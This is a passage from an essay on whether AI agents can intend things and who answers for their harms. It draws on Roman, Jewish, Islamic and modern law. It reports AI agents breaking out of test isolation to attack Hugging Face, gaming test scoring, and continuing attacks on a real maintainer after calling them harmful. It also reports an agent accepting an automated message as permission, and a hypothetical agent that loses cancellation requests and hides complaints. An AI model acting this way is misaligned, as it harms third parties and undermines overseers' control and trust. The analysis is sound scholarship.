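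Other researchers have repeated the first experiment on models whose internal workings are open to anyone. They confirmed that such models can detect an intrusion, but found that the models often cannot identify it. The models tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple", and they need to write more text to name the concept correctly than to notice that something is wrong. This suggests that they detect a general disturbance rather than observe their own thoughts. Results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In one set of tests, models had a detection rate of only 0.3%. When the researchers gave them an accurate description of how a model might introspect, the rate rose to 39.2%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

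Later work on whether models disown words they didn't produce gives more reason for caution. In realistic tasks, leading models sometimes disavow words that researchers have inserted into their responses, but this depends on the task, whether it went well, and even hidden details of formatting. A model is more likely to disavow the words if the style is wrong, and more likely to return to its usual answer if they express a preference it does not share. A model's statement "I didn't mean that" may therefore show only that the words don't match its usual style. A court should give such a statement less weight than it would give the same statement from a witness.

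### What the Hugging Face attackers wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from another research organisation wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) about the incident. They could read the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting.

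The investigators had AI analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, with more than one motive allowed per agent. The analysts labeled 97 agents as interested in how the test was scored, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' work, 66 in getting shared resources such as passwords, and 21 in helping their peers. Understanding the scoring seemed to be the main motive for about 60 agents. METR did not have time to check these labels closely. It found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful.

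The agents' behaviour supports the label about scoring. Each had to obtain a secret code by exploiting a particular flaw in a program, but many of the tasks were impossible because of errors in the test. The agents soon worked out how to produce the codes without solving the tasks. If they had wanted only the codes, they would have had no reason to continue, just as the pricing agent has no reason to cut prices once its rival is sure to close. They continued because they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject codes they had obtained improperly, though OpenAI had not set up any such check. Only that false belief explains their behaviour, which is why Ward and colleagues define intention by what the agent believes.

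The agents also seem to have known that they were going beyond their task. METR found no case of an agent deciding that the attack was part of its task. One noted that it had permission to attack only its assigned target. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did, but a few agents hesitated. One refused to take part because it thought the activity was malicious. Another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to data, saying this would be social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed.

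Some of the agents behaved as though they could bind themselves. One had promised to run an experiment for the others that would probably ruin its own chance of success. When it tried to delay, another agent pressed it to keep its word. The first agent noted that its "gut" was against going ahead, but reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go". METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment. An agent that treats its promise as a reason to act, and weighs that reason against its own interest, comes closer to Bratman's idea of commitment than the pricing agent does.

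METR had already urged investigators to ask what "motives" lay behind such incidents. The Decoder put the word in quotation marks, but METR's own report mostly does not. Describing agents as having motives is convenient, but it also makes predictions possible. One agent, which had organised much of the earlier cheating but was not a main coordinator of the attack, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test. Someone who knew this could have expected the agent to lose interest if it found no connection. It apparently did lose interest, although METR notes that it may simply have used up its budget.

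### Calling an attack harmful and carrying on

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. During a hacking test with internet access, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project run by someone who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went outside the test's limits in nine of 43 runs.

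In its reasoning, the model had called the people it was attacking "personas", which suggests that it took them for part of the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, it did not intend to harm a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the project's maintainer was a real and unrelated person, then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

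After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the test's limits, but it still continued the attack in every run, even after sixteen edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real.

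Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning that it reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses AI to write code would have the same file. The researchers listed fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated, and found none for the opposite conclusion. A model that was merely bad at telling real people from simulated ones should have made mistakes in both directions, so the pattern is fairly good evidence that the model's goal was shaping its beliefs.

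It is harder to say whether the model knew it was attacking a real person. Abbott and Sarch's test for knowledge gives a mixed result, because Mythos 5 confirmed the fact when asked but did not rely on it in its plans. A human arsonist who admitted knowing that the house was occupied would gain nothing by adding that he had not thought about it while lighting the fire. But the researchers asked their questions in separate runs, so the questions may have prompted one copy of the model to judge the attack harmful when the copy that carried it out had made no such judgement. Among the runs in which a model attacked, 11% to 57% contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm, depending on the model.

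In a separate review of other incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 worked hard to upload a malicious package to a public software repository, Anthropic found two recurring faults: biased reasoning about whether Claude was on the real internet, and recklessness, which it described as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". The behaviour in the UK test looks similar, but a criminal lawyer would ask whether the model was aware of the risk. If it was unaware because it had reasoned its way into dismissing the evidence, wilful blindness may be the nearest legal concept.

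The case for awareness is stronger for an OpenAI model. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), the model often considered in its reasoning which targets were within the limits of a simulated test, then attacked targets outside them. It also often asked for permission and treated an automated message as granting it. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked less often but did not stop. By asking for permission, the model at least treated it as relevant, even though it accepted a bad excuse for having it.

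### Actors, and goals that change

A skeptic can object that the model is playing a part, not forming intentions. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, has suggested thinking of a chatbot as a performer that takes on whatever character fits the text. On this view, an agent in a hacking test has in effect been cast as a hacker, and it no more intends an attack than an actor playing Macbeth intends to kill the king.

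A functionalist would reply that the actor uses a blunt dagger because his own aims, such as finishing the play with everyone alive, override Macbeth's. Nothing in the evidence shows that Mythos 5 had a similar aim behind its role, since it did not stop when given added proof that the target was real. If a role guides a system's planning and its use of real tools, it functions as an intention.

The objection is stronger when a model believes its surroundings are staged, as an actor does in a theatre. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their study because it was too often aware of the simulation. They still recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in simulations as evidence, partly because some models say they are in a simulation when they are in real use.

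Role-play also makes it unclear whose intention is involved. The same model can play a pious scribe in one conversation and a swindler in the next, and small changes in a prompt can change the goals it seems to pursue. Mythos 5 gave different verdicts on the same attack depending on whether it was answering a question or working on a task. It therefore seems a mistake to ask what the model intends in general, but the functionalist can ask what a particular run of it intends, because Bratman's plans need to be stable only for as long as the project lasts. Some of the agents at OpenAI kept to their projects for days. One that had little time left wrote up its findings and handed them to a newer agent with the same task, which took over the research.

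Today's AI agents are stable enough for us to say what they are doing, and perhaps to say that one bought a ticket on purpose. Promises and vows require more stability, because they still bind the person who made them after circumstances and moods have changed. A run that ends on Tuesday cannot keep a promise due on Wednesday. Another run of the same model could keep it, but only if someone passed on the promise, and it is not obvious why the second run should be bound by it.

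### Understanding and experience

Searle, who wrote about constitutive rules, was also the best-known critic of the idea that computers understand anything. In 1980, he imagined a man in a closed room who knows no Chinese but has a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he uses the rulebook to write replies so good that they think he is fluent. He understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position because it also manipulates symbols according to rules. If he was right, a machine that says "I baptise you" does not understand what baptism is.

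Functionalists usually reply to Searle's Chinese room argument that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rules and records may understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, so that nothing remained outside him, and still understand nothing. Many functionalists think this only moves the system into his head. The dispute has lasted more than forty years, and neither side has produced a result that the other accepts as decisive.

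It may be possible to apply many legal and religious rules without settling the dispute. A Jewish or Muslim jurist judges whether a child has understanding by the child's age and abilities, without a theory of meaning. By that standard, the agent that refused to let another agent email a researcher showed some grasp of what the message would be, since nothing in its task mentioned emails or researchers. Mythos 5's bad arguments about the maintainer don't rule out understanding, since clever people also argue badly when they want something. Both incidents cast more doubt on whether these systems respond to moral reasons, which Duff requires for criminal responsibility, because the agents could state such reasons but usually went ahead regardless.

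The other objection is that nothing without consciousness can intend anything. On this view, an AI agent no more intends what it does than a river intends to carry water to the sea. Searle defended a more careful version in the 1990s. He accepted that people have unconscious beliefs and intentions, but held that a state counts as a belief or intention only if it could in principle become conscious.

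Some qualification of that kind is necessary because people have intentions they are not experiencing. A woman who plans to see the dentist on Friday still intends to go while she is asleep on Thursday night, and a priest whose mind wanders during a baptism still intends to baptise. A functionalist takes these cases to show that a state can be an intention without being experienced. On this view, the woman's plan is an intention even while she sleeps because it shapes what she does on Friday morning. A defender of Searle will answer that she could wake up and think about her plan, whereas an AI system may not be capable of conscious thought at all.

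A model can sometimes bring its plan to mind, in the sense that it can report the plan. Lindsey claims only functional awareness for his models, meaning that their reports depend on their internal states in the right way. A model could meet that standard with or without experience. A judge or cleric who requires experience can therefore reject every current machine, but nobody has a test for experience that both sides would accept.

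Contract law does not require consciousness. A sacrament or an Islamic prayer can be valid without devout feelings, though the authorities assume that a conscious being is performing it. Consciousness matters more for merit and blame, where it seems wrong to praise or condemn something that has no inner life.

The table compares the evidence with five capacities that the rules mention or assume.

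| Capacity | Where rules call for it | Evidence that AI systems have it | Evidence against it, or gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Criminal purpose; a priest's virtual intention | Agents pursued goals for days and divided up the work (METR) | Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them |
| Knowledge | Knowing and reckless crimes; approval of a will's terms | Agents often noted that they were exceeding their task (METR); Mythos 5 called its attack harmful when asked (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Mythos 5 did not act on that judgement, and may have made it only because someone asked |
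| Self-commitment | Promises, marriage, oaths | One agent treated its promise as a reason to act against its own interest (METR) | Nobody confirmed that it kept the promise; a run ends and cannot answer for it later |
| Understanding | Discernment in Islamic prayer; da'at in Jewish law | One agent recognised an unrequested email as social engineering (METR) | Moral reasons rarely changed behaviour; Searle's objection remains unsettled |
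| Inner experience | Merit; blame; perhaps "consciously" disregarding a risk | None that separates experience from reports of it | Introspective reports are unreliable and show functional awareness at most (Lindsey) |

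## Who answers for what an AI system does?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face cannot compensate anyone because they own nothing, and no court can summon them. Only a person or an institution could answer for this kind of harm, but perhaps none intended or foresaw it.

### Harm that nobody foresaw

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that in some such cases nobody can justly be held responsible. On his account, a person is responsible for a result only if he controlled it, meaning that he knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. The manual for an ordinary machine gives the user this control by telling him what the machine will do. A man who burns down his house with a candle is therefore responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

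A machine that learns upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a robot dog that adjusts its walk to save its battery. It learns that galloping uses less power, gallops through the apartment and injures a small child. The parents only switched the toy on, and the manufacturer could not have predicted which gait it would learn. If neither had enough control over the dog, nobody is responsible, which Matthias calls the responsibility gap.

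He argues that programmers lose control gradually. Someone who writes every line of a program can find and correct a mistake, but the designer of a neural network can only test it from outside. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes to learn, so an error no longer shows that somebody did poor work.

Matthias makes the gap look wider than it is by mostly treating moral and legal responsibility together. The manufacturer may deserve no blame for the gallop and still be the right party to pay the hospital bill. Matthias notes that societies already share the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. The gap in moral responsibility is harder to close, because insurance doesn't make anyone blameworthy.

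### Choosing, controlling and profiting

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses "fatalists" for people who think the gap can't be resolved and "deflationists" for those who think existing institutions can cope with it. Most replies to Matthias fall between these two positions.

One reply is that control matters less than he supposed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) considers a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car during the seizure, but he is responsible because he knew the risk and chose to drive. By the same reasoning, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible if it kills civilians. He only has to foresee that accidents of this kind can happen, not when or where. The chapter concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

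The significance of this concession depends on how broadly one describes the harm. Parents can foresee that a moving robot might bump into a child, but not that it will start galloping to save its battery. The driver's case also depends on the risk being too high to take. If he had gone ten years without a seizure and his doctor had cleared him to drive, most people would call him unlucky. Whoever chooses to deploy an AI agent likewise takes a risk, but may not be wrong to take it.

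The chapter adds that a gap might not matter much, because an engineer can repair a faulty system without anyone being punished, and a funeral can affirm a victim's worth. Both points are true, but a company that pays nothing for the harm has less reason to pay for the repair.

Another reply turns Matthias's principle into advice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), on AI agents that write software, holds that people should answer for a system only if they had the authority to halt it, could see what it was doing, and had the tools and time to intervene. Otherwise blame falls on whoever was nearest. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) recount in *Operational Agency* that prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The prosecutors charged the safety driver instead, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some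 blame, since investigators found that she had been streaming a television show, but she had not designed the software or the test.

On its own, the control principle would reward companies for giving up control. A firm that removed the off switch would have less to answer for than one that kept it. The two replies therefore have to be applied together, because giving up control is also a choice someone makes.

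Lawyers have also long held that whoever benefits from an activity should bear its losses. This principle works well for compensation, since a company that earns money from ten thousand agents can spread the cost of the one that goes wrong. It is a poor basis for blame, because making a profit doesn't show a guilty mind. It also doesn't cover a hobbyist who releases a harmful agent and earns nothing from it.

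### Slaves, children and oxen

Long before computers, lawmakers dealt with actors that could choose but could not answer for themselves. A Roman slave could not own property or be sued, yet many slaves ran businesses with a *peculium*, a fund that the master let them manage. Mukherjee and Chang explain that the master was liable in full if he had ordered the transaction, but only up to the value of the fund if the slave had been trading with it. If a slave stole or damaged something, the master could either pay for it or hand the slave over to the victim.

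The peculium suits AI agents in that it ties a person's liability to what they authorised. Under it, the woman whose shopping agent spent $4,900 on a flight would have owed no more than the fund she had given the agent, unless she had ordered that purchase. But the peculium worked partly because slaves could hope to buy their freedom with their savings, which gave them a reason to trade carefully. Slaves were people whom the law wrongly treated as property, and nobody has shown that an AI agent has anything comparable at stake.

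Legal systems differ on who pays when a child causes harm. English and American courts generally hold parents liable only for their own carelessness, while French law holds them liable even when they were not at fault. The *Majalla*, the civil code that Ottoman jurists drew up in the 1870s mainly from Hanafi law, makes the child pay out of his own property and exempts his guardian. An advantage of the common-law approach is that the care required of parents depends on what the child can do, so they must watch a toddler more closely than a teenager. Owners could likewise supervise a reliable AI agent less closely. But children mature in a fairly predictable order, whereas an AI agent may write excellent software and still fall for a simple fraud.

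Under the Mishnah, the oldest code of rabbinic law, a man who sends fire with a child is liable before Heaven if the fire spreads, but a human court cannot make him pay. According to one opinion in the Talmud, this applies only if he gave the child a glowing coal, which the child then fanned. On this view, if he handed over an open flame, he must pay, because damage was certain. His liability depends on how dangerous the thing he handed over was, whereas the rule about adults who supervise a child making matzah concerns whether the child's work counts. An AI agent with permission to read files resembles the child with the coal, and one with the password to a power station is closer to the child with the flame.

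The goring ox in Exodus is probably the best old model for deciding who answers for what an AI system does. If an ox gores another for the first time, its owner pays half the damage, and the rabbis let the victim collect only from the value of the ox. Once it has gored three times and people have warned the owner, he pays in full. Nevins (2019) explains in *From Mishpatim to MobileEye. Who is Responsible?* that the rule depends on what an owner could reasonably expect.

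The rabbis attributed intention to the ox. The Talmud distinguishes goring, in which the animal means to do harm, from trampling a pot or eating a neighbour's crops. The ox's intention determines the kind of damage, but it does not make the ox answerable. The owner at first pays less for goring, because it is unusual for an ox to set out to hurt something, while any ox may step on a pot.

Nevins applies these laws to self-driving cars through another Talmudic case, in which a string catches on a chicken's foot and the chicken breaks things as it hops about. Anyone who tied the string there is liable. Nevins finds it hard to say who corresponds to that person when a car crashes, because the passenger, the dealer, the manufacturer and the programmer all contributed. He says he doesn't know the answer yet, but suggests that whoever is closest to the action should be at least partly responsible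 and could then sue the others. This gets the victim paid quickly, but it has the fault the control principle was meant to avoid.

An ox's reputation comes only from its own behavior, but thousands of people may run copies of the same AI model. If one copy deletes a company's records, every other owner has reason to watch for the same behavior. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that, because of published incidents, a company deploying an agent should already know about this kind of harm. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk rather than an excuse, and each accident that becomes public narrows the gap that Matthias described.

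The comparison with an ox is weaker for a machine that understands a great deal. In the Mishnah, the Sadducees, a Jewish group who were rivals of the Pharisees, ask why a master must pay for damage done by his ox but not by his slave. The Pharisees answer that a slave has understanding, and if his master angered him, he could burn a neighbour's crops to make the master pay. This argument assumes that the slave has a grudge. If an agent has no grudge, its intelligence is a reason to guard it more carefully rather than to release its owner from liability.

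### Wrongdoing through an agent

Jewish law normally treats a person's agent as the person himself, but not when the agent is sent to commit a sin. If a man sends someone to steal for him, the thief is liable and the sender generally is not. The Talmud's reason is that the thief should have obeyed God's command instead of the sender's. The sender is still liable in some cases, such as when he has an agent misuse sacred property.

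Two of the Talmud's sages set more general limits on the principle while discussing how a thief can acquire stolen goods through his courtyard. Ravina held that the principle covers only an agent who is himself bound by the prohibition, and Rav Sama held that it covers only one who can refuse. A courtyard meets neither condition, because it is not bound by anything and cannot refuse what enters it.

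Suppose a man tells his AI agent to empty a neighbour's bank account. On Ravina's view he is liable, because the commandment against theft does not apply to the agent. On Rav Sama's view he might escape liability if the agent could have refused, as many AI models do when they recognise a theft. It would be strange if he escaped liability by using a model that was more likely to refuse. Ravina's version also fits the original reason better, since a machine can't be faulted for not listening to God if God gave it no orders.

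This principle concerns wrongs that the sender asked for. Islamic law has a broader distinction between causing harm directly and causing it indirectly. Under the *Majalla*, someone who causes harm directly must pay even if he meant no harm, but someone who causes it indirectly pays only if he acted wrongfully. If a man digs a well in a public road without permission and an animal falls in, he pays for the animal, but if somebody else throws it in, that person pays.

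Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI agent to tidy a client's files, and it deletes ten years of records. If the agent is a tool, the bookkeeper destroyed the records directly and must pay. If the agent's own choice led from his instruction to the loss, he is only an indirect cause and pays only if he did something wrong, such as giving the agent access it did not need. In that second case, the client would often recover nothing, because the agent has no property.

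Under the *Majalla*, an owner also does not pay for what his animal does of its own accord, unless he saw it happening and failed to stop it, or his neighbours had warned him to tie up an ox that gored. This rule seems the closest comparison for an AI agent that nobody directed to do harm. The rule would protect a careful bookkeeper the first time, but not one who had read about such deletions and left his only copy within the agent's reach.

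### What a corporation means to do

Corporations have no minds of their own, yet courts find that they knew and intended things. Under vicarious liability, a company pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, whether or not its managers were at fault. This doctrine is hard to extend to AI agents because it requires someone else to have committed a wrong, and the law treats an AI agent as property, which cannot commit one. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a founder whose agents scrape websites and prepare a pitch for investors without supervision. Kolt thinks it will be hard to hold the founder vicariously liable if the agents break the law.

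Courts can also treat the state of mind of senior officers as the company's own. This method tends to favour large companies, whose senior officers are far removed from daily work. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged full price. The House of Lords held that the store manager was not senior enough for his carelessness to count as Tesco's. Senior officers may know even less about daily work if AI agents replace the staff.

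In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) sets out a third approach, which she calls Systems Intentionality. A company shows what it intends through the systems, policies and practices it actually uses. She compares the company to a cook. If someone follows a recipe for pancakes, we know he means to make them, even if a food processor does the mixing or an assistant is daydreaming. If he says he was trying to bake a cake, he has to explain what went wrong, and nobody will believe him if he makes pancakes every week.

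By the same reasoning, a company generally intends to run its systems and knows what features they need to work. Whether it intends a particular result depends on how the system is built, including its default settings and the steps it leaves out. The company can show that the result was a mistake, but this is harder if it saw the result and changed nothing. Bant counts automated tools among these systems but insists that code makes no autonomous decisions, so the intention belongs to the company.

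Suppose a chain of gyms has an AI agent handle cancellations, tells it to keep as many members as possible, and then finds that the agent has begun to lose people's requests. The chain can plausibly call this a mistake if it corrects the problem within a week. But if it sees cancellations halve, receives hundreds of complaints and leaves the agent alone for a year, the lost requests would count as intended under Bant's approach. A court would not need to find a manager who wanted this, or to decide what the agent wanted. The Singapore judges in *Quoine*, by contrast, looked at what the programmer knew.

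The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, partly accepted this approach in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). The case concerned a college whose students paid for courses with government loans. The college removed enrolment safeguards although it knew that, without them, unsuitable or unwitting people might stay enrolled until it could claim their fees. Two of the seven judges, Michelle Gordon and James Edelman, separately used reasoning like Bant's to find that the college had acted knowingly. Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems. Bant believes two other judges arguably endorsed Gordon's analysis. According to Sprintlaw's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Productivity Partners Pty Ltd*, the Federal Court later imposed substantial penalties on the college and its parent company.

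Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of senior people. Bant objects that companies could then deny responsibility for practices that developed informally, which might include much of what employees now do with AI agents. Shane Herbst and Kanaga Dharmananda, writing in The Australian Law Journal (2026), argue that Bant's model goes too far, because it attributes to corporations knowledge they do not have and could penalise companies that try to comply.

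Their objection would have some force against the gym if the agent also answered the complaints and marked them all as resolved, so nobody at the company ever saw one. But the company chose to let the agent handle complaints about its own conduct, which looks more like wilful blindness than innocent ignorance. The objection is stronger if the company tested the agent well and it misbehaved once, in a way nobody had reported before. English courts still rely mainly on attribution from individuals, and Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, says that English law lacks a stable way to deal with fault spread across an organisation.

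### Laws that send the claim back to people

California has ruled out the simplest way to exploit the gap. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban narrow but targeted. In California, the maker of the robot dog could not defend itself by saying that the dog chose to gallop, but it could still make Matthias's argument that nobody could have foreseen the galloping.

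Other states have focused on the status of AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine legislatures that have considered or enacted laws denying AI systems consciousness, personhood or moral status. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House approved a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), a pending Ohio bill would bar AI systems from marrying, owning property, leading a business or bearing liability. The bill's sponsor told News From The States that courts must be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind."

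The Regulatory Review objects that such laws are premature and close the question permanently. "Permanently" is an overstatement, since a later legislature could repeal them. A better objection is that they conflate legal personhood with consciousness, which the law has always treated separately. Corporations are legal persons without being conscious, so a state could refuse personhood to AI without declaring whether it is conscious. Denying personhood also does not determine which human should pay.

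The Law Commission of England and Wales took a more open view in *AI and the Law*, a July 2025 discussion paper. It warned of liability gaps, in which no person is liable for what an AI system does, and identified causation and mental states as particular difficulties. It described legal personality for AI as perhaps the most radical answer. The Commission thought that current systems might not be advanced enough to justify this, but that the question deserved discussion now. The paper made no recommendations.

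On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The case may soon show how well existing law handles harm involving AI agents. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. These claims concern what the company knew and did, so if they succeed, OpenAI will be liable whether or not the agents intended to attack anyone.

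### Names and money for AI agents

A victim first has to find out whose agent caused the harm. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that would tie each AI agent to an identified legal person, with digital instruments that state what the agent may do and allow someone to revoke its authority. Companies would deal only with registered agents. This would help an airline find out who is buying a ticket. But fraudsters would have good reason not to register, and identifying the person who must respond to a claim wouldn't establish whether that person was at fault.

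Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts determine fault by examining an agent's goals, predictions and safety features as evidence of what the people behind it chose. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and it creates further agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. A court would map how each person and program contributed and divide the blame among developers, deployers and users. The agents would remain property. The method is only as reliable as the available records, and it cannot find fault where everyone involved took reasonable care.

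Some agents may have no identifiable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an owner may die while the agent keeps running, or may hide behind anonymous shell companies. A state could give such an agent limited legal standing, so that victims could sue it and collect from money set aside for that purpose, a modern peculium. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea.

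The main danger is that owners would use the agent to avoid liability. If an agent with €50,000 causes €400,000 of damage, its victims lose €350,000 unless they can recover it from someone else. The Romans made the master pay in full for what he had ordered, but people seldom order the accidents that AI agents cause. Compulsory insurance, which many countries already have for cars, would protect victims better, and the agent would not need legal standing.

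If a thousand copies of one agent are running and one commits fraud, it is also unclear whether the copies share one fund or each need their own.

### Whom people blame

In experiments, people readily blame machines, though philosophers often say that doing so makes no sense. Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha (2021) ran two studies, each with 200 participants, about bail decisions that either a human or an AI system had made or advised on. Participants blamed the humans and the AI systems about equally and held them equally responsible as causes. But they gave the humans more responsibility of other kinds, such as a duty to see that things go well in future.

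Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer (2021) had 513 people read about an agent that knowingly risked causing serious harm. The agent was described as a human, a group or a robot. Participants judged all three similarly and attributed similar knowledge to them. When given the option to say that the robot "knew" only in a metaphorical sense, they mostly declined. But they blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once someone has been hurt, people may sense the danger of letting the responsible humans off.

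People can blame a machine without wanting the law to recognise it. In another project, with 3,559 participants, Lima and colleagues found that people wanted to punish AI systems, although they did not believe that punishment would deter the systems or give them what they deserved. They were also unwilling to let AI systems hold assets, which the systems would need to pay a fine. These judgments are poor evidence that machines deserve blame, but they suggest that voters might reject the modern peculium.

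In a further experiment, Kneer and Stuart told 347 people about an AI system that risked poisoning others by using a new fertiliser, and varied how sophisticated the system was. The more capable it seemed, the more willing participants were to call it reckless and blame it, and the less they tended to blame the person using it. This finding has the most troubling implication for courts, because AB 316 stops a company from arguing that its AI system acted by itself but not from describing the system to a jury as remarkably intelligent.
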